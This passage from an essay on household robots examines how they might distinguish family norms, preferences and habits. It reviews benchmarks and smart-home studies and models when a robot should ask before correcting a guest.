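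But TAACo uses a person's reasons only to predict more about that person. One participant said the robot should never operate the stove because it is a fire hazard, and another refused help with cake batter because they were particular about cooking. A fire hazard would matter to everyone in the building, while the other reason would matter only to the participant who gave it, but TAACo would record "do nothing" in both cases. In the hallway, it could learn that Ana wants stray shoes on the rack when guests are present and that Caro wants hers left alone. It couldn't combine these preferences into a rule, or learn what either person expects of Dev.

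The more recent *EgoAsk* asks about objects while people are using them. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. When the user picks something up, the system lists questions a robot would need answered to help with it and removes those whose answers it has already learned. It gives each remaining question two scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to the current activity and one for usefulness later. It multiplies the two scores and asks the question with the highest product, or none if every product is 0. If someone drinking from a cup answers "I only use this cup for water", the system stores the fact that this particular person uses this particular cup only for water.

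Eighteen people tried the system in a laboratory furnished like a home, putting away everyday objects while imagining that they owned them. They found it easier to tell what the robot still needed to know when it asked questions than when they had to decide what to teach it. Eleven liked questions during the task best, though some said the questions interrupted them. The study was designed to measure the burden of teaching, so it can't show how well the system would learn a real family's habits.

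EgoAsk can ask whether other people may use an object, so some of its questions concern demands on others. If Ana says that nobody else may wear her slippers, the robot learns that she objects to others wearing them, but not whether Ben and Caro accept her claim. EgoAsk is less likely to ask about Dev's shoes, because it derives its questions from tasks the robot could do with an object. When Ana puts her own shoes away, it might ask where she keeps them, but it would have little reason to ask what guests should do with theirs.

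### Following a household's rules

*LUDIUS*, which appeared in November 2026, tests robots in homes with several people and covers both preferences and rules. Kim and colleagues wrote 750 scored episodes and 210 that only supply background, which together form six simulated weeks. Three weeks follow an older married couple, an engaged couple and a pair of roommates. The other three focus on safety, requests that affect several people, and one family's Korean Lunar New Year customs. One AI model controls the robot and another plays the residents. The robot's model receives information about the rooms and what the residents say, then chooses actions such as speaking, searching or handing something over.

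The robot has the week's house rules and can also search notes from earlier conversations during an episode. A language model makes these notes by extracting lasting facts, including preferences, schedules, promises and further rules, and recording the day the robot learned each one. Each search returns ten facts, chosen for how similar they are to the question and how recent they are.

Kim and colleagues test preferences and rules as separate skills. For preferences, the robot must remember what a particular person likes, owns or usually does. When Margaret asks for her usual bowl, for example, it must bring the blue one, because the green one is Arthur's. The robot fails if it applies one resident's preference to another or infers a habit from one observation.

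Rules apply to everyone who meets their conditions, and the robot has to follow them while still doing what the person asked. If the rules forbid speakers after ten at night and someone asks for the news, the robot should turn on the television without sound and show captions. It fails if it plays the sound or refuses to turn on the television.

The table shows the percentage of episodes that some of the models passed.

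| Model | All episodes | Several people | One family's customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5 | 77 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0 | 71 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3 | 71 | 82 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1 | 63 | 87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0 | 65 | 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.3 | 56 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 13 | 37 |

All of these models did worst when a request affected several people. They were also better at remembering facts about people (an average pass rate of 87.4%) than at working out what each person knew or believed (66.1%). These averages cover the best model from each of six developers. Difficulty working out what people know or believe would matter for inferring norms, because norms rest on what people expect of one another.

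The scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of the episodes in the first three households with a minimal interface, and 79.5% after Kim and colleagues added better tools, searchable memory and fuller instructions. They caution that simulated residents may react differently from real ones. Each episode also starts from a history in which the robot has always behaved correctly, so its mistakes in one episode don't affect later ones.

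To check whether the models were following the rules they received, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 of the episodes about the Korean family. In one, the robot now had to serve children before elders instead of after them. Seven models had passed the original versions 57 times in total, and they passed the reversed version in 56 of those cases. In the one exception, Gemini 4 Argon searched its memory until it ran out of permitted steps, so that failure doesn't show that it defaulted to the usual custom.

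This is useful for households with unusual rules. If Ana's list said that guests must keep their shoes on, these models would probably not insist on the more common rule of taking them off. The models were less reliable when someone lifted a restriction. In one episode, Emma wanted something filling before an exam. The rules forbade seaweed soup before exams, and Grandma had said that everyone could share the food from the ceremony table. Kimi K3 correctly avoided the soup, but told Emma that the ceremony dishes were off-limits. In Ana's home, the same mistake would mean asking Dev to take off his shoes after Ana had told him he could keep them on.

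### Following a rule and finding one

The robot in *LUDIUS* knows about rules because somebody has stated them. If Ana's list said that everyone, including guests, takes off their shoes at the door, the robot would only have to notice Dev's shoes and choose a polite way to mention them. Without that entry, it would have only a month of observations of each resident. The benchmark defines the habits it observed as personal routines, which the robot can use to bring Ana her slippers. Kim and colleagues don't ask the robot to decide whether three matching routines amount to a rule.

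They don't ask it to separate habits from preferences either. In one of their examples, a resident has had a glass of wine after ten on several evenings. When the resident says it's too early to sleep and asks whether there is anything to drink, the robot is supposed to bring wine. That is a reasonable guess, but the resident may have been drinking wine out of habit and might have preferred tea.

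A robot can sometimes act correctly without making these distinctions. In another episode, Arthur says he is going to wash and picks up a blue towel. His own is grey, and Margaret has said that the blue one is for guests. GPT-6 Astra told him he had the guest towel, while GPT-5.6 Sol just said, "All right, Arthur." The robot doesn't need to know whether keeping the blue towel for guests is a household norm or only Margaret's preference, because Arthur would probably want to be told either way. The distinction matters more with Dev, because it would be false to tell him that the household has a rule if only Ana minded.

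A robot also has to use its general knowledge differently when it infers a rule than when it follows one. When the rules say to serve children first, the robot should ignore what most families do, and the reversed episodes show that current models can. When it has no rules and sees a grandmother served first, it has to consider what most families do as evidence, along with who was served when, whether anyone objected to a different order, and whether the grandmother was just sitting closest to the kitchen.

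Finding a rule can also be much harder than following one. In *NormGym*, the test with arbitrary hidden rules, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when it knew the rule as when it had to work the rule out, even though it could see who broke it. Neither *NormGym* nor *LUDIUS* tests whether a model can tell if an unexplained pattern, such as people putting their shoes on the rack for a month, is a norm, a preference or a habit.

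## What goes wrong when one is mistaken for another, and when should the robot ask?

A robot can mistake a shared norm, a personal preference or a habit for either of the other two, so there are six possible errors. They differ a good deal in whom they affect and how long they last. An error usually makes life worse for one person in particular, and it lasts if that person says nothing to the robot or if the robot's own actions keep producing evidence for it.

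### Six confusions

Mistaking a preference for a norm is probably the hardest error to correct. Suppose Ben likes the living room at 19 degrees and sets the thermostat to that every evening. The robot mistakes this for a household rule, so when Caro turns the heating up, the robot turns it down again and tells her why. Ana and Caro are cold, but after a few evenings they give up and put on jumpers. The robot then records everyone complying, which seems to confirm the rule.

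Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Just Automate It*, interviewed 21 Taiwanese families about how they use energy at home. One father capped the water heater at 42°C because he thought it wasteful to heat water further and then mix it with cold. His wife felt cold in the shower and raised the heater to 50°C in winter, but he turned it back down. Eventually she gave in and got used to adjusting the temperature herself before showering. A robot that mistook his preference for a household rule would have recorded her adjustments as breaches.

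The opposite error, taking a norm for a preference, can begin when one person waives a rule. The family doesn't allow phones at dinner. One evening, when Ben and Caro are eating alone, Ben says he doesn't mind if she has her phone. The robot concludes that the rule was only Ben's preference, and the next day it brings Caro her phone in the middle of the meal. This is unfair to Ana, and also to Ben if he meant only that one evening. The error tends to get corrected, because someone who cares about the rule is usually at the table to complain. If Ana is often away, though, the robot may keep bringing the phone until nobody expects anyone to follow the rule, and its mistaken record that the family has no such rule becomes accurate.

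When the robot mistakes a habit for a norm, it often inconveniences guests. Ana, Ben and Caro always sit in the same chairs, though none of them would mind swapping. Dev, a guest, sits in Ben's chair, and the robot tells him to move. If Ben hears this, he'll say "sit anywhere" and the robot will learn from the correction. But if Dev moves before anyone comes in, the robot may count his moving as compliance with a norm.

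If the robot mistakes a norm for a habit, it can cause harm the first time it acts on that mistake. Ana and Ben have agreed that whoever goes to bed last leaves the hall light on for Caro when she is out. The robot takes this for a habit of forgetting the light and switches it off, so Caro comes home to dark stairs. The family would correct the robot the next morning, but someone might already have fallen. Hong and colleagues interviewed a mother who similarly left the staircase lights on whenever her mother-in-law stayed.

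The remaining two confusions mainly affect the person whose behaviour the robot has misread. Suppose Ben eats biscuits in front of the television at ten and wants to break the habit. A robot that mistakes the habit for a preference brings him the tin. He eats the biscuits because they are there, which seems to confirm that he wanted them, and the robot's arrival becomes another cue to eat. He could tell the robot to stop, but he may not think to, because he is acting out of habit.

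Mistaking a preference for a habit is easier to correct. Ana leaves her book face down on the arm of the sofa to keep her page. The robot assumes she forgot it and shelves it, and she objects the same day. The error lasts longer with someone who can't easily object. Participants in *Strangers in the Room* (2020), a study of ethical concerns about smart homes, worried that devices meant to keep elderly relatives safe might undermine their autonomy. If Ben's mother moved in after a stroke that affected her speech, the robot might tidy away things she had placed deliberately and hear no complaint.

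### Whose wishes become the rule?

The robot is most likely to mistake a preference for a rule when the preference belongs to the person who set up the robot. In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) call the people who add functions to a smart home "pilot users" and the people who live with them "passenger users". Their survey and interviews suggest that this division is common in shared homes. The researchers also found that smart homes reflect the pilots' values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives. According to *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020), which summarises a study by Geeng and Roesner, the pilots are usually men. Their interest in the devices gives them more power in the home, while others rely on them to make changes.

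Hong and colleagues found that fathers more often configured the devices, while mothers more often gave reminders and adjusted settings when circumstances changed. One mother could alter the air-conditioning schedule only on her husband's phone. In another family, the father sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't turn on the lights by voice in the morning, and she thought the voice assistant was broken. The study covered 21 families in one country, all with smart or energy-related devices, so it can't show how common such cases are. But in homes like these, a robot that inferred household norms by counting instructions would mostly learn the preferences of whoever gave the most.

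Asking only one partner whether a couple agree may not help the robot much. For *Thermostat wars?* (Sintov, White and Walpole, 2019), 112 people made 1,568 diary entries about the temperature at home. Men were significantly more likely than women to report agreements and compromises, and women were marginally more likely to report conflicts. If Ben tells the robot that he and Ana have agreed on 19 degrees, the robot should still ask Ana.

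Children have less control over devices than adults, but they have some. In one of the Taiwanese families, the voice assistant responded most reliably to the eight-year-old son and least reliably to his mother, who had to ask him to repeat her commands. The same weakness would be worse in a household robot, because it might fail to recognise an objection and record silence instead. For teenagers, the greater worry is parental control. Participants in *Strangers in the Room* widely agreed that parents could be too controlling in their use of such devices.

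Guests and people who work in the home have the least influence. Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (*I would have to evaluate their objections*, 2021) asked 386 US adults whether they would turn off or move a smart device that made someone uncomfortable. The table shows how many said yes without conditions.

| Who is uncomfortable | Would turn off or move the device |
|---|---|
| Someone they live with | 76% |
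| A visiting friend or relative | 65% |
| Someone working in the home | 36% |
| A neighbour | 29% |

Many of those who answered "it depends" wanted to judge the person's reasons first, but visitors rarely give any. When Cobb and colleagues asked what people had done to feel more comfortable around devices, 33 described direct steps in their own homes, such as unplugging or covering one, and only six described doing this in a friend's or relative's home. One respondent wrote about such visits, "I just live with their decision." The survey was about privacy, but Dev would probably be just as reluctant to argue with his hosts' robot about a chair.

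Carers are in a similar position to guests, but they can't easily stay away. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, cites research showing that whoever installs a device generally sets the terms of its use. A landlord could also own the robot. *Respectful Things* (2026) asks how a device should divide its loyalties among partners, other tenants and a landlord, and warns that such technology could make unfair power relations seem normal. A robot could reduce that risk by recording how many people have supported a rule and whether any of them had a real chance to object.

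### Would better classification be enough?

A robot can also identify a norm correctly and still do harm by upholding it. Critics of norm-following robots complain that their builders tend to assume norms are good for the people who follow them. Better classification would answer some of the critics' objections, but others would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake.

One objection is paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. A company might build a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, because many people disapprove of swearing. If nobody in Ana's home demands clean language, classification solves the problem, because there is no household norm to uphold. But classification isn't enough when people do make conflicting demands. In *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, Civit, Stower and colleagues imagine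 a robot that serves food and drink to a user whom a nutritionist has advised to eat less sugar. When the user asks for a soda, the robot knows what each of them wants and why, but still has to decide whether to bring it. If it sides with the nutritionist, the user may fetch the soda himself and ignore the robot's suggestions from then on. One of their solutions is for the robot to explain the nutritionist's view and offer water.

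Under majority rule, 51 people out of 100 can choose a norm for a robot they all share, and the other 49 have to live with behaviour they think is wrong. In Ana's home, two parents can outvote Caro on everything, including her own desk. If the robot kept a separate entry for each resident, it wouldn't tell Dev that the whole family agrees when they don't. But it would still need some way to decide whose wishes to follow, and counting the people on each side isn't enough to decide that fairly.

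Pluralistic ignorance, in which people uphold a norm that most of them privately dislike, can make a correct classification harmful. The psychologists Prentice and Miller found that many college students thought they were unusual in disliking heavy drinking, although many of their classmates disliked it too. A robot that recorded a drinking norm on that campus could well be right by Bicchieri's definition, but if it then upheld the norm, it would give each student another reason to believe that the others approved. Even a robot that knows everyone's private views may be unable to help. If Ana, Ben and Caro have each told it in confidence that they find the shoe rule tiresome, it would need their permission before telling the others.

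Norms can also go out of date, sometimes within weeks, as the handshake did in much of Europe in 2020. When Caro starts keeping her shoes on, the robot can't tell at first whether she is breaking the rule or is the first to abandon it. A robot that updates too slowly will enforce a rule the family no longer wants, and one that updates too quickly will drop a rule they still care about. Good classification helps because the robot can notice when Ana and Ben stop objecting. But if it reminds everyone at the door, it prevents the breaches that would show the rule has lapsed. The family might keep taking off their shoes for years after the carpet has gone, partly from habit and partly because the robot keeps reminding them.

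The last objection is that a robot can change norms merely by being there, and could help end a norm even if it classifies it correctly and follows it perfectly. Every family in the Taiwanese study valued not wasting energy, and parents taught this largely by reminding their children to switch things off. A robot that switched off the lamp whenever a child forgot would save the same electricity, but the child would no longer have to remember. In one family, a grandmother was already having this effect by turning off the boys' lights as she passed, without knowing that their mother was trying to teach them to do it themselves.

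### When is a question worth its cost?

Whether the robot should ask depends on how probable the norm is and on what each mistake would cost. Suppose it has reached a probability of 0.86 after Ben's request to Dev, and another guest arrives while Ben is in the kitchen. The robot can tell the guest about the rule, say nothing, or quietly ask Ben. Let wrongly correcting a guest cost 5, wrongly staying silent cost 2, and asking a resident cost 0.5. These numbers are invented, and so are the others in this calculation. If p is the probability of a norm that covers the guest, and Ben always answers correctly, the expected costs are:

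- speaking: 5(1 − p)
- staying silent: 2p
- asking: 0.5

The expected loss is 2p for silence, 5(1 − p) for speaking and 0.5 for asking. Asking is therefore better than silence when p is above 0.25, and better than speaking when p is below 0.9. At p = 0.86, the expected loss is 1.72 for silence, 0.70 for speaking and 0.5 for asking, so the robot should ask even though it is fairly confident. If nobody is available to ask, it should speak when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

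In this calculation, the robot should use the probability of a shoe norm that covers guests, not the probability of any shoe norm. After Ben said nothing about Dev's shoes, the probability of some shoe norm was 0.36, which would be high enough to justify asking him. But the probability of a norm that covered Dev was only 0.06, so the robot should not ask.

In general, the robot should ask when p is between q/s and 1 − q/w, where q is how bad it is to ask a question, s how bad it is to wrongly stay silent, and w how bad it is to wrongly correct someone. The table shows how this range changes.

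| Situation | Wrong correction (w) | Wrong silence (s) | Question (q) | Ask when p is between | At 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary guest | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.90 | Ask |
| Ana's new boss | 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.975 | Ask |
| An old friend who would laugh it off | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.50 | Speak |
| A new white carpet | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.90 | Ask |
| The only resident at home is on a work call | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.80 | Speak |
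| The only resident at home is asleep | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | Never | Speak |

Raising the penalty for a wrong correction moves only the upper limit, and raising the penalty for silence moves only the lower one. Raising the penalty for asking narrows the band from both sides. With the ordinary penalties for the other two, the band disappears when the penalty for asking reaches 10/7, or about 1.43.

The people who suffer from a mistake may also have no say in choosing these numbers. Owners in Cobb and colleagues' survey were much less willing to accommodate workers than friends. If Ana rated the harm of embarrassing a cleaner at only 1, the robot would treat the cleaner as it treats the old friend and correct her whenever p was above 0.5, although the cleaner might mind as much as any guest. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum harm rating for wrongly correcting any visitor.

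Repeated questions annoy people. Suppose each further question in the same week costs 0.25 more than the one before. The band then shrinks quickly:

- second question: 0.375 to 0.85
- third question: 0.50 to 0.80
- fourth question: 0.625 to 0.75
- fifth question: no band

At 0.86, the robot would ask only if it had asked nothing else that week. Otherwise it would correct the guest without asking, which seems a poor way to avoid bothering the family. It would do better to save its questions for decisions that will come up again. If one answer settles what to do on ten similar visits, the penalty for asking stays at 0.5 while the penalties for mistakes are ten times as high, and the band for asking widens to between 0.025 and 0.99. That band is somewhat too wide, because the robot would learn from the visits anyway, and the rule may change.

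Answers can be wrong too, since a resident may describe a personal taste as a rule. If Ben's answer is wrong one time in ten, the expected loss from asking is 0.5 plus a tenth of the combined expected loss from the two mistakes, or 0.5 + 0.1 × (5(1 − p) + 2p). The band in which asking is best then runs from about 0.43 to 0.85. At 0.86, the expected loss is 0.74 for asking and 0.70 for speaking, so asking Ben is no longer worthwhile. A second opinion from Ana might still be worth having if the rule will matter on many later visits.

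Some evidence suggests that people would rather have a robot ask than guess. Li, Milani and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, surveyed 301 people in the United States and 435 in China. In one scenario, a robot had to order groceries without knowing, for example, how its owner wanted to pay. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated asking the owner 5.97 on average and looking up past purchases 3.72, while Chinese participants rated them 5.35 and 4.47. In another scenario, a robot overheard that a dinner guest might be allergic to the food, and participants in both countries most preferred it to tell only the owner, discreetly. This suggests that the robot should ask Ben out of the guest's hearing. But each participant judged a single imagined occasion, so the survey can't show how people would feel about being asked many times.

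### What can the robot do while it is unsure?

The robot could follow the pattern itself without demanding it of anyone else. For example, it might wipe its wheels before crossing the carpet and say nothing about Dev's shoes. People seem to accept a robot that behaves this way. Li and colleagues also described a domestic robot that keeps to the right in hallways and meets someone walking on the wrong side. Participants in both countries wanted it to give way, although those in China were more sympathetic to a robot that kept to its side.

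One objection is that someone else then has to enforce the rule. Several mothers in the Taiwanese study were tired of constant reminding, and some families wanted a machine to take it over. When one mother asked her son whether a robot would be more effective than her reminders, he said yes, "because it is not a person". A robot could reasonably do this if everyone concerned had agreed to the rule, but it would be a bad choice for enforcing a rule it had only guessed. Another objection is that compliance can create a norm. Dev sees the robot wipe its wheels, concludes that the family is strict about the carpet, and takes off his shoes. Caro sees him do this and concludes that guests are supposed to. If the robot told Dev that it was only being careful with the carpet, he would have less reason to infer a rule.

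A robot that stores observations instead of labels avoids committing too early to one interpretation. An entry might record the source, the person concerned and the circumstances, as in "Ben asked Dev to take off his shoes, Tuesday, wet weather". If Ben later says that he was worried about the slippery tiles, the robot can reinterpret the entry, which it couldn't do if it had stored only "no shoes indoors". Hong and colleagues propose something similar for smart homes, where a setting could show whose comfort it serves and residents would have to reaffirm defaults from time to time. Reaffirming defaults would also help with outdated rules, but it adds to the questions the robot has to ask. A robot that checked each of forty rules once a year would have to ask a question roughly every nine days.

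Such a record could also expose private information about the family. Ana could learn from it what Caro does when she is alone, or what Ben really thinks of the shoe rule. *You, Me, and IoT* (Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini, and colleagues, 2020), which draws on 13 interviews and a survey of 508 people in shared US homes, lists surveillance and the mistrust it causes among the main ways connected devices lead to conflict. The robot should let people see and delete the entries about themselves, keep private answers private, and discard details once they no longer affect a decision. The robot will lose some evidence this way, and even with a careful record, it still has to act when the doorbell rings.

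It could then choose an action that is easy to undo, such as offering Dev slippers. Suppose four guests in five take the hint if the family has a rule for guests, and the offer is only a little awkward, a loss of 0.5, if there is no rule. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 2 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p), or about 0.41 when p is 0.86. That is less than the loss from asking a question, as it is throughout the original band from 0.25 to 0.9. But the robot learns very little from the offer, because guests may accept slippers out of politeness. Over ten visits the expected loss would be about 4.1, while a single question has a loss of 0.5 and could settle the matter. Undoing an action also may not undo its effects. If the robot turns the heating down and Caro catches a chill, turning it up again won't help her much, and an embarrassed guest will remember the remark even if the robot apologises.

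Finally, the robot could ask the household together. Civit and colleagues include this among nine things a robot could do when users want different things. Others include waiting for the users to agree, choosing a compromise, or alternating between preferences in proportion to their weight. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) presents a more formal method, in which each user marks an option as liked, disliked or neutral and gives arguments. If one user likes an option that another dislikes, an algorithm weighs the arguments and picks one preference. The robot can act on that preference, but being picked doesn't make it a norm, and the robot shouldn't record it as one.

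A joint discussion would let people hear one another's reasons, but it may not suit families who settle things through everyday reminders. One mother told Hong and colleagues that her family would never hold a meeting about saving energy. Families that do meet may not speak freely. Caro, for example, may agree with her parents because they are sitting opposite her. The robot could ask each person separately first, and raise the matter with everyone only if their answers differ and they agree to discuss it.

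A question to the whole household is also the most likely to create a norm. Suppose nobody has ever thought about guests' shoes. The robot asks at dinner whether visitors should take them off, and Ana says, "I suppose that would be nice." Ben and Caro now believe that she expects it, and each knows that the other heard her. The next time Dev visits, Caro asks him to leave his shoes at the door. The family may be happy with the new rule, and many household rules probably begin with a casual remark. But the robot should date the rule from that dinner. If it takes Caro's request as proof that the rule already existed, it will be using a rule it helped to create to explain why people went barefoot in the month before.
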